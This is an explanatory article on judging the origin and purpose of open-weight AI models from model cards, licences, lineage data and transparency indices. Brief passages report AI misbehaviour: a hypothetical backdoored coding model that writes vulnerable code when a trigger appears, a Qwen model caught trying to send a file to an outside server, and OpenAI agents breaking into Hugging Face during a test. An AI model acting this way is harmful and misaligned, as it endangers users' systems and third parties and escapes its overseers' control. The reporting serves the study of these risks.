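# Judging the origin and purpose of open-weight AI models from public information

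## What is published with an open-weight model, and what do provenance and intent mean?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that the model learned in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machine, change it and share it. With closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, customers send requests to the company's servers and don't receive the weights. Most open-weight models reach the public through Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and individuals upload models, each on its own page. Longpre and colleagues, who traced the download history of 851,000 models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, call the site the primary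 global platform for sharing them.

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model for use at work may ask who made it, what it was made from, and whether it will do anything on the company's network that its developer has not mentioned. They have three sources of information: the files, whatever the developer has written about them, and test results.

### What the download contains

The largest files hold the weights. Users can run and measure them, but they contain no readable record of how they were produced.

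A small configuration file gives the number of layers, their width and the other dimensions of the architecture that software needs to load the weights. It is weak evidence of origin. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all use the same building blocks, as Help Net Security pointed out in *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, so two models with matching configurations may share weights or come from separate training runs. The tokenizer, which cuts text into the tokens that the model processes, is also weak evidence, because developers reuse one another's tokenizers. StableLM and Pythia both use GPT-NeoX's tokenizer, although neither descends from the other.

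The model card is a page published with a model that describes how it was made, its use, its limits and its test results. The uploader writes it, and some uploaders fill in far more than others. A card can also be false, for example if it presents a modified copy of someone else's model as trained from scratch. A licence sets out what the user may do with the files. For larger models, the developer sometimes adds a technical report, a paper on the architecture, the training method and the test scores, which the developer has often measured itself.

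Developers usually release the weights without the material used to produce them. Dunivin (2026) notes in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, a study of model use in scientific papers, that developers who call a release "open source" often withhold the training data, the training code and their data-filtering procedures. Developers also rarely publish training logs, the records kept during a run. About half of the leading models on Hugging Face come with no information about the chips used to train them, according to the platform's autumn 2026 survey, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

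An outsider with the training data could search it for a particular book or piece of propaganda. A well-funded outsider with both the data and the training code could repeat the training and compare the results. An outsider with the training logs could see whether the run started from random numbers or from another company's model.

### Open-weight and open-source

Many people use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, distinguished them in 2024 in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. To meet the definition, a developer must release the parameters (the weights), the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and "data information". InfoQ (2024) reported that this information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially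 equivalent system". Under the definition, weights count as "open source weights" only if the data information and code used to produce them are also released.

A model with a permissive licence can still fail the definition, because the licence sets out what users may do with the weights but doesn't establish where the weights came from. Current flagship models from Chinese developers are released under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, according to a Stanford analysis covered by the technology site The Decoder in *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Both licences put almost no limits on use, modification or redistribution.

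The Open Source Initiative expects developers to share all the training data they legally can, but its definition deliberately allows for raw data that cannot be shared freely. A model can therefore qualify as open-source even if some of its training text is not public. Ai2, an American non-profit research institute, publishes more than most: training data, the mixes in which it combined them, evaluations, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Outsiders can use such a release to trace how the final weights were produced.

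In *The ATOM Report*, a survey of open language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) count any weights that people can download from Hugging Face, whatever the licence or documentation. They consider "open-weight" the most precise term for these models.

### How one model comes from another

Most models on Hugging Face are derivatives, which uploaders make by changing the weights of an existing model, called the base model. They can change the weights in several ways.

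Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples, such as Korean-language text. Each training step changes the weights slightly. If the base model has weights *w*, the fine-tuned model has weights *w* + Δ, where Δ is usually small compared with *w*. Some developers publish only a compressed version of Δ, called a LoRA adapter, which users must add to the right base model for it to work.

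Merging combines the corresponding weights of two models with the same architecture, typically two fine-tuned versions of one base model, and needs no training. In the simplest case, each merged weight is a weighted average, α*w*₁ + (1 − α)*w*₂, with α between 0 and 1. The publisher of a merged model may know little about either original.

Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The usual method rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values (sixteen at four bits per weight). A model with 27 billion weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, takes up about 54 gigabytes at sixteen bits per weight and about 13.5 at four. The rounding slightly alters what the model does, but anyone who knows the original can usually still recognise the model.

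In distillation, a developer gives a large number of prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce its answers. These answers are a kind of synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model. The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights. It can differ from the teacher in size and architecture, and can start from random weights or a third company's base model. It may still pick up the teacher's phrasing, opinions and mistakes.

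A fingerprint is a measurable pattern in a model's weights or outputs that can be used to recognise its relatives. Fine-tuning and quantisation tend to leave the patterns in the weights largely intact, which is why tests of descent can work. A student model trained on its teacher's outputs rather than built from its weights can be linked to its teacher only through its own outputs.

### Three questions of provenance

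Provenance covers who made a model, which earlier weights it was built from, and what data it was trained on. For any one model, the answers to these questions can be unrelated to each other.

The name of the account that published a model is the easiest thing to find and often the least informative. Unsloth, a community account that uploads quantised and ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models, was the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the platform's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Many people who build on Alibaba's Qwen models are therefore building on Unsloth's copies. 凤凰网 reported that in September 2026 about one in seven new repositories on the site (pages with the files for a model, dataset or application) came from software that identified itself as an AI agent, so a person may not have made the upload. To assign a model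 a nationality, Lambert and Brand use the country where its publisher has its headquarters, which they call an imperfect proxy.

One part of provenance is the model's lineage, the chain of models its weights descend from. Singapore's national AI programme is building its flagship model on Qwen, so the publisher is Singaporean and the lineage is Chinese. A publisher can name the base model, but if it does not, or names the wrong one, tests on the weights can sometimes identify the actual base model.

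What data the model learned from is the hardest of the three questions to answer, partly because the answer includes the data used to train every earlier model in its lineage. Someone who fine-tunes a model can list every example they used and still not know what the base model was trained on. If some of the data is synthetic, the answer also includes the training data of the model that generated it.

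If a Canadian firm fine-tunes a Chinese base model on answers from an American one, the question of whether the result is "a Chinese model" has three parts: the model's lineage, its training data and the firm's location. A lawyer worried about licence terms needs to know the lineage, while a buyer worried about slanted answers needs to know both the lineage and the data. The firm's location matters mainly to someone who wants to know whom to hold responsible.

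### Four senses of intent

Developer intent is what a developer meant by a release or by a model's behaviour, as distinct from what the model does. In arguments over open-weight models, people use "intent" to mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The *stated use* is the purpose, such as help with programming, that the developer gives in the model card or licence. Anyone can read it, and it shows what the developer was willing to put in writing.

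The *reason for giving the weights away* is commercial or political. A company may want developers to get used to its models and then rent its servers, or it may want prestige or a government's favour. The Stanford researchers regard Chinese developers' move to permissive licences as a deliberate strategy to speed up adoption abroad. Like most claims about this kind of intent, that is an inference from conduct, and a company can have several reasons at once.

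*Behaviour trained in openly* is behaviour that the developer acknowledges teaching the model, such as refusing to help with weapons. People may object to the behaviour, but the developer's intent is seldom in doubt.

People most fear *behaviour hidden on purpose*. A backdoor is such behaviour, trained into a model and usually set off by a particular input, called the trigger. For example, a programming model could write sound code until a request names a certain company, then write code with a security hole. Ordinary testing would probably miss this because the testers would have to happen on the trigger.

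Much of what a model does falls under none of these headings because nobody intended it. CNA (2026) reported that the Canadian AI company Cohere caught a Qwen model trying to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test, but could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. All outside testers face this limit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government within the standards agency NIST, can measure how often a model does something, but that rate does not show whether anyone intended it. A derivative model also has more than one developer, and someone who fine-tunes a model with a backdoor may pass the backdoor on unknowingly.

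### How many models, and whose

At the end of November 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models, up from more than 2 million in 2025. Its spring survey (Hugging Face, 2026) found that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

The same survey, from March 2026, found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year, the largest share of any country. The Stanford analysis had found 17.1% for August 2024 to August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. Part of the difference is real growth. Lambert and Brand, who follow about 1,500 mainstream language models, recorded 97 million cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2025 and 1.15 billion a year later, when American models had 723 million. But the share depends partly on how downloads are counted. The Decoder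 also published a table that counts only the downloads a model receives in its first year, which gives a Chinese share of 44.2% for 2025. In Lambert and Brand's narrower set, Chinese models account for about 56% of all downloads up to March 2026.

None of these numbers measures how much a model is used. A download is any request for a model's files, so a test script that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that copies a model once and serves it to all its staff adds one.

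Derivatives are a somewhat better sign of what developers build with, and the Chinese lead is larger there. By Lambert and Brand's count, Chinese base models accounted for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. The Stanford figure for September 2025 was 63%. The share can be lower in individual countries. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that 49.3% of the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026 had a Chinese base, up from 1.2% in 2023. American models were the base for 35.9% and Korean models for 14.9%.

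Qwen makes up most of the Chinese total, but published counts of its derivatives differ. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in August 2026 and more than 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 in August, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Different counting rules may explain such gaps. Hugging Face's spring survey found 113,000 Qwen derivatives, and more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

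All these counts of derivatives also depend on what uploaders report. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by the "base_model" tag on a model's page, which records the parent model. They exclude models with five downloads or fewer and copies that only repackage a model for home computers. If an uploader builds on Qwen and leaves the tag empty, the new model is not counted in the Chinese share, so the 70% covers only derivatives whose uploaders declared the parent.

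## How much does a model card tell its reader?

Hugging Face stores each model card as a text file. A short machine-readable header has fields for items such as the licence and the parent model (the "base_model" tag), and free text follows. Hugging Face offers a template for the free text, but uploaders can ignore it.

### From the 2019 proposal to Hugging Face

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that every trained model come with a short document under nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Factors are the groups of people, instruments and surroundings across which a model's accuracy might differ, and the paper asks developers to report test results separately for each. For example,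 the card for a system that detects smiles in photographs would give its error rate for older women as well as its average error rate.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives less room to a model's origin than to its purpose. Under model details it asks for the developer, date, version and training method, but none of the nine headings it proposes covers which earlier model the weights came from. It also accepts that some developers cannot describe their training data fully.

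Liang, Rajani and colleagues found in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024) that most Hugging Face models with many downloads had a card. Uploaders filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

### What developers write now

In a more recent survey, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found cards for all but two models, an explicit licence for 425, "safety-specific fields" for 376, and an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses such as fraud, for only 106. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the researchers didn't count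 it because the models' cards and licences don't refer to it.

Chae and colleagues measured how much the cards covered safety by listing words for each of twelve risk categories from a NIST document on generative AI. For each category, they counted the models whose documentation contained at least one of that category's words. Information security was the most common, with 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk with 256 and harmful bias with 183.

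They also tested whether popular models have fuller cards. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords, whichever curve they fitted. The developer's identity mattered more. Cards for Meta's and Google's models contained many of the keywords, while cards for Qwen models contained few. When the researchers grouped cards by the similarity of their text, several developers' cards formed separate clusters. All 500 models are heavily downloaded, so the popularity result does not show that an obscure model's card is as full as a famous one's. Developers reusing one template for a whole family of models would also produce such clusters.

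Counting keywords is a crude way to measure what a card covers. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk includes any word beginning with "capabilit", and the list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability". A card that praises a model's coding capabilities counts towards both of the largest categories, even if it never mentions weapons or hacking. The totals are given only by category, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 288 and 256 come from such words. "We tested for bias" and "we did not test for bias" also count the same. A card in Chinese would score close to zero because the keywords are English. A card that leaves its safety results to a linked technical report would also score close to zero.

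In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) sorted the contents of 100 Hugging Face model cards into eleven categories and graded each category as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the architecture, the evaluation metrics and the computing requirements. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and about 60% addressed bias, often superficially, and only about 20% discussed interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. The cards were also hard to compare because they used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone.

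The same researchers built a 100-point scoring system and applied it to 50 models, open and closed. Safety evaluation is worth 25 points, critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks 20, training data 15 and general model details 15. The other four sections share the remaining 25. For each item, software searches the web for public documentation, three language models grade what it finds, and the majority decides the score. The whole evaluation cost less than $3.

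The 50 models together lost the most points on deceptive behaviour (148), followed by hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each item is worth 4 points per model, so the maximum loss on each was 200. Large developers such as xAI and Anthropic scored about 80% overall, compared with 40–65% for smaller providers.

These scores count any public information, so a model with a thin card can score well if its developer has published a long report elsewhere. The paper doesn't describe a comparison between the language models' grades and those of human readers. The scores are also a poor guide to provenance because "model dependencies", the item closest to lineage, is worth 1 point out of 100. If that item covers the base model, a developer would lose very few points by concealing it.

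### Proposals for a fuller card

Chae and colleagues consider origin more important than performance figures. They object to warnings such as "may generate harmful content" when a card doesn't explain what the developer tested. They also object to the lack of a standard way to disclose that a model learned from another model's outputs. Someone who downloads such a model cannot tell whether its tendency to refuse certain requests comes from its own developer or from the other model.

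One proposal is a separate safety card on which the developer would name the base model and its exact version, state whether it merged models, and list any other model that influenced the training. For each model listed, the developer would tick what it did: write synthetic data, act as the teacher in distillation, supply preferences to imitate, score outputs during training, or only act as a judge in testing. Where possible, the developer would estimate the share of training data that came from those models. The developer would also report observed behaviour, such as how often the model refuses a harmful request disguised as fiction. Benchmark scores would be optional.

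They also redraft the Apache 2.0 licence to include an acceptable-use policy. Since 61.4% of the 500 models have a permissive licence, a separate policy on a developer's website may have little legal force. Under the redraft, anyone who changes a model must say so in its model card, and anyone who trains a new model on the original or its outputs must begin the new model's name with the original's.

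Developers would still write these cards themselves. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that selective disclosure is harder when the card, the policy and the licence must agree, and that outside audits and platform checks would help. Requiring the documents to agree seems a weak safeguard for origin, because a developer that wants to hide a base model can leave it out of all three. Audits and platform checks are a stronger safeguard, but readers would then be relying on the checkers rather than the card.

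### What happens to restrictions down a lineage

Anyone who uploads a fine-tuned model has to copy over the original's licence and warnings, or they won't appear with the new model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly this information is lost. They collected 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and used tags, card text and patterns in repository names to find about 1.03 million links between parent and child models. They then selected 1,916 models that sit at the top of a lineage and have licences restricting use, for example by forbidding surveillance, and followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps.

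The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, starting from 100%, about 59% would still show a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also used a broader test, counting a descendant as auditable if public information was enough to determine its status. This usually requires a known licence for the model and its ancestors. The auditable share was 38% one step from the original, sometimes rose above 50% between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They set their "governance horizon" at seven steps because that is where the share first drops below 20%. With a threshold of 40%, the horizon would be one step. Most models are probably closer to the top of a lineage than to the seventh step, so the loss at the first step is more useful to someone choosing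 a model.

Errors in the links between models could make these figures too high or too low. When the researchers compared their method with a language model's judgements, the two agreed on most parents, but the method also found parents for nearly a third of the repositories that the language model judged to have none. An unrelated model wrongly listed as a descendant would look like one that had lost its restrictions. Models whose uploaders left no trace of a parent are missing from the lineages. A restriction that disappears from a card may still legally bind users.

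For comparison, Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, the main repository for Python software, where each package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires modified versions to carry the same terms, and followed the packages downstream. The average strictness of the licences fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth. The parallel with models is loose, because the GPL governs how people share software, while the restrictions on models govern what people do with them. Still, the comparison suggests that openness alone doesn't explain the losses among models.

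The researchers then simulated rules that Hugging Face could impose. A rule that models with no stated licence inherit their ancestors' licence barely changed the horizon until the platform enforced it almost everywhere, because many lineages have no stated licence anywhere. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better, raising the average horizon to about 8.5 steps when half of the missing cases complied and to nearly 20 when three quarters did.

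### Reading one card: Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026 as a preview of the architecture planned for Qwen4. The model card on Qwen's Hugging Face page has a short introduction, a list of the model's dimensions, two tables of benchmark scores with footnotes, and long instructions for running the model. The table below sorts the card's main claims by the kind of evidence that could confirm them.

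| Claim in the card | Evidence that could confirm it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| **From the files** | | |
| 48 layers, each 2,560 numbers wide, with 512 experts | The configuration file | Nothing |
| 125 billion parameters, plus 51 billion and 4 billion | The sizes listed in the index of the weights | Nothing |
| Context of 262,144 tokens | The configuration file | The setting doesn't show how well the model answers at that length |
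| **By testing** | | |
| Lower latency on long inputs | Timing against an older Qwen model | Expensive hardware |
| 62.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test | Running the test again | The Qwen team corrected some of the tasks, so a tester needs its version |
| 73.9 on CoWorkBench, a test of office work | Running the test again | The test is Alibaba's own |
| **On the developer's word** | | |
| The choice of training algorithms, and fewer training steps as a result | Training logs | The card doesn't include them |
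| Stable training with the new design | Training logs, or a costly repeat of the run | As above |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a product on Alibaba's cloud service, is based on this model | The product's weights | Users of a cloud service see only its outputs |

The parameter count illustrates how much an outsider can learn from the files alone. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning each layer contains many small networks and only a few of them run for any given token. The card gives "125B with 6B activated" and separately lists 51 billion parameters in an n-gram embedding, a large lookup table for pairs and triples of tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* notes that the 125 billion figure covers only the main model and gives a total of 176 billion.

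A user who lacked the hardware to run the model counted its parameters from the public configuration file and weight index, and posted the results in the discussion on Qwen's page. Each expert has three matrices of 2,560 by 640, or about 4.9 million weights, so 512 experts in each of 48 layers hold about 121 billion parameters. The lookup table has 20 million entries of 2,560 numbers each, or 51.2 billion parameters. The user put the size of the files at 360 gigabytes, which is 180 billion parameters at two bytes each. That matches the card once the remaining 4 billion, in a part that drafts several tokens ahead, are included. The card is accurate here, but a buyer who read only the card's first number would plan for about 250 gigabytes, which is 110 too few.

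The benchmark scores are harder to check, and readers need the footnotes to interpret them. On SWE-bench Pro, the card lists scores of 62.5 for the model and 53.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. The Qwen team ran its own model on a corrected version of the test but used the officially published score for Claude, so the gap may partly reflect different conditions. For DeepSWE 1.1, another programming test, the team ran the models with two different sets of supporting software and reported the higher score. To its credit, the team describes these choices and includes results on which competitors did better, such as NL2Repo-Bench, where DeepSeek's model scored 54.2 and Qwen's 48.1. The card does not explain why the new model gained 16.5 points over Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE but only 0.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which the same user asked about, doubting that better handling of long inputs could account for the gain.

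The body of the card has no information on the training data, the intended uses, any safety tests, or whether training started from random weights or from an earlier Qwen model. It would not help a reader judge reports such as Cohere's, of a Qwen model trying to send a file to an outside server. It links to a technical report, whose title mentions architecture, efficiency and training stability. Of the headings in the 2019 proposal, the card covers the model's details and metrics but omits most of those about use and harm. A keyword count might still find three risk categories in the card, because "interact", "environment" and "hacking" are all on Chae and colleagues' lists. The introduction describes how the model's components "interact at scale", a comment in the sample code mentions "environment variables", and a footnote on one of the programming tests mentions "reward hacking".

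The licence is easier to check than the rest of the model card, because a reader only has to read it. In a discussion titled *Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?*, a user quotes the opening of the Qwen Community License 1.0, which grants broad rights free of charge. Most past Qwen models used Apache 2.0, so a reader might wrongly assume that this one does too.

### Copies that keep the original card

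Hugging Face also hosts modified copies of the model, and some reuse text from Qwen's card. For example, yobo2u published a quantised copy, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-AWQ*, and explains at the top of its card that the experts' weights are stored at four bits and the other parts at their original precision. The uploader warns that standard software may load the files incorrectly, and reports their own test results, including 148 paired cases in which the copy never failed where the original had succeeded. Qwen's card follows under a heading that identifies it as the original, so a reader can see which claims are yobo2u's and which are Alibaba's, and that the benchmark tables describe the model before quantisation.

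SautronH20 published a model called *Lexia.V0.05*, but the heading on its card is still "Qwen3.8-Flash-Next". The introduction, dimensions and benchmark tables are Qwen's, and the sample code still specifies Qwen's model. The "we" announcing a new architecture refers to Alibaba's researchers, not SautronH20. A reader can't tell from this text what SautronH20 changed, if anything. Lexia could be an exact copy, a fine-tuned version or another model with the wrong card attached, and the benchmark scores would apply only to an exact copy.

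A keyword count would give Lexia's card and the original almost the same score, since their text is nearly identical. Chae and colleagues' template would rule out Lexia's card, because it bars developers of derivatives from copying the base model's safety card word for word. If Lexia is a modified version, their draft licence would also have required its name to start with "Qwen". Without such rules, the files are better evidence than the card. Hugging Face publishes a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, for each large file. If Lexia's checksums match Qwen's, the weights are identical. If they differ, someone would have to compare the weights themselves to learn whether the two models are related.

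## Do Chinese developers disclose less than Western ones?

Alibaba and DeepSeek disclose less than OpenAI and Anthropic about safety tests and monitoring after release, but more about architecture and training methods. Critics often treat gaps like those in the card for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as typical of Chinese developers. However, few large developers anywhere say much about their training data, and Meta and Mistral, two of the best-known Western developers of open-weight models, also have poor records on safety reporting.

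### How Stanford's index scores companies

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have compared companies' disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large model with many uses, such as Qwen or GPT.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items worth one point each. Of the items, 34 concern the data, computing power and methods behind a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and the effects of that use. In October 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame still described the index as being in its third edition (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026).

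The items are fairly strict. For example, to earn the point for data size, a company must give a total for each kind of data, such as text or images, to at least one significant figure. The researchers scored one flagship model per company as of May 2025, including Qwen 3 for Alibaba, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 for Meta and o3 for OpenAI. Seven companies answered the 100 questions themselves. For the other six (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI), the researchers searched websites, model cards and papers, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points. The researchers did not audit the companies' claims, so a specific but false claim could earn a point.

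The average score was 41. IBM got 95, followed by Writer, an American firm that sells AI to businesses, with 72 and Israel's AI21 Labs with 66. DeepSeek got 32 and Alibaba 26, while Midjourney and xAI, both American, came last with 14 each. Wan and colleagues report that American companies other than IBM averaged 36.5, against 29 for the two Chinese ones. Without Writer as well, the American average falls to 31.4, so the national gap depends heavily on IBM and Writer, which are unusually open.

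### Alibaba and DeepSeek item by item

Wan and colleagues give percentages for the main groups of items. The table shows them as points for eight of the companies.

| Items (maximum points) | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | Mistral | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the scored model | Open | Open | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
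| How the company acquired its data (12) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Size and make-up of the data (5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Computing power for training (9) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Architecture and model dependencies (4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Capabilities (4) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Risks (5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Safety measures in the model (5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
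| Monitoring after release (7) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Data on usage (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All 100 items | 26 | 32 | 31 | 18 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 95 |

Alibaba and DeepSeek did best on architecture. Part of their lead over OpenAI and Google comes from releasing weights, because the configuration file released with them was enough to earn Alibaba the point for a detailed architecture. Meta scored the same for the same kind of release. But the Chinese companies' technical reports disclose more than these files do. Alibaba described every stage of Qwen 3's training and its purpose. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and lost points it had earned the year before for describing its training stages and their objectives.

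DeepSeek ranked third of the 13 companies for disclosure about computing power, after IBM and Writer. It disclosed its hardware, how long the final training run took, who owned the computers and how it divided them among its teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral scored zero in this category. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* lists DeepSeek, however, among ten companies that gave no figures for energy, carbon emissions or water. The others include Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

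Eight of the 13 companies, none of them Chinese, scored zero on the size and make-up of their data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one point, for data size. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, and only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train its model. IBM shows that a company can sell AI and still disclose this information. The index leaves out non-profits, including Ai2, which discloses much more than either Chinese company because it publishes its training data.

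The two Chinese companies had the same score on 88 of the 100 items. Both scored zero on monitoring after release, which includes how to report a security flaw, whether the company discloses incidents and whether it promises not to sue researchers who test its model in good faith.

### Why Alibaba lost points

The index team publishes its reason for every score. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, relies mostly on the Qwen 3 technical report.

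Alibaba got the point for data size because it gave a total of 36 trillion tokens. It got no point for the mix of languages because it listed 119 languages and dialects without saying how much of the text was in each. It also mentioned books, programming and science, but the researchers gave no point for subject matter because "only very high level domains are referenced". Someone worried about propaganda in the training data could learn very little from these answers.

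Alibaba disclosed only part of how it acquired the data. It used one Qwen model to read text from PDF-like documents and another to clean up the result. It also used Qwen models specialised in mathematics and programming to write textbooks, questions and code. Naming these models and their purposes earned Alibaba both points for synthetic data. Alibaba did not say whether it had crawled the web or bought data, and the researchers concluded that it "does not make methods for acquiring pretraining data adequately clear". They found no mention of licensed data in Alibaba's own documents, although the company appears to have signed a deal with China Media Group, the state broadcaster.

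Alibaba scored zero on all ten items about risks and safety measures. The researchers found "scattered references to general safety considerations" but no list of the risks Alibaba had considered and no test results. One item, on how the company prevents theft of the weights, is a poor fit for an open-weight model, but Alibaba could still have earned the point by stating that it had no such measures. Several other items work the same way. For example, a company earns a point if it says that no outsider tested the model before release.

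Some scoring decisions went in Alibaba's favour. It earned a point for naming its computing provider because a help page describes Alibaba Cloud as Qwen's developer, though the page doesn't explicitly state whose computers trained the model. It earned another for disclosing which models Qwen 3 depends on, because it explained that the smaller versions learned from the larger ones by distillation. This helps trace lineage, but it relies on Alibaba's own account.

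A developer that publishes a detailed report on one model may not publish one on the next. Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, on 2 August 2026 and released its weights within a week. When DeepLearning.AI, an American education company, described the release later that month in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba had published neither a technical report nor a model card. Alibaba said it had built the model from Qwen3.5, and its release notes described some of the reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores for its attempts. It had not disclosed the training data or most of the method. A developer can publish a report weeks after the weights, but people who adopted the model immediately did so without one.

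### Safety tests and outside ratings

Only four of the 13 companies tested their model for risks and published the results when they released it: Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, but neither did Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI, so the Chinese companies were not unusual on this item. Results published later do not count, so a company that scored zero may still have published a safety test.

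OpenAI's good safety scores are also weak evidence about the models it gives away, because they are for o3, a closed model, and the index did not cover gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family. Mistral's score of 18 is for a closed model too. Chae and colleagues found that the model cards of widely used gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Mistral models ranged from sparse to extensive in their coverage of safety terms.

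A second set of ratings comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Twice a year it grades companies on their safety practices and disclosures. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies using public information and a survey. 민 (2026), in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, reported that Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral an F.

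NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, which carries a report by the news agency AFP, places xAI seventh, DeepSeek eighth and Mistral last. That leaves fifth and sixth place for Alibaba and Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu. (A later line in the article gives a different order for the Chinese companies.) The bottom three companies and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lost them some marks that better practices would not have earned back. Mistral told AFP that the institute's framework did not suit its approach to developing models.

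민 reported that the institute also criticised the companies at the top, saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped "red lines", the levels of risk at which they had promised to stop development.

Neither set of ratings covers Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, or MiniMax. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who writes the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, says that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. Safety reporting is often sparse elsewhere too. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, which test qualities such as fairness and safety.

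### Who learns about an incident?

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI published its own account. Colville asks whether the public would hear about a similar incident at a Chinese company.

China's 2025 National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal duty to tell the public either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have still disclosed several incidents. Colville worries that in China both the developer and the victim would report to the authorities, so the public could not count on hearing from either. This is a reasonable inference from the rules, but he does not identify an incident that companies kept quiet this way.

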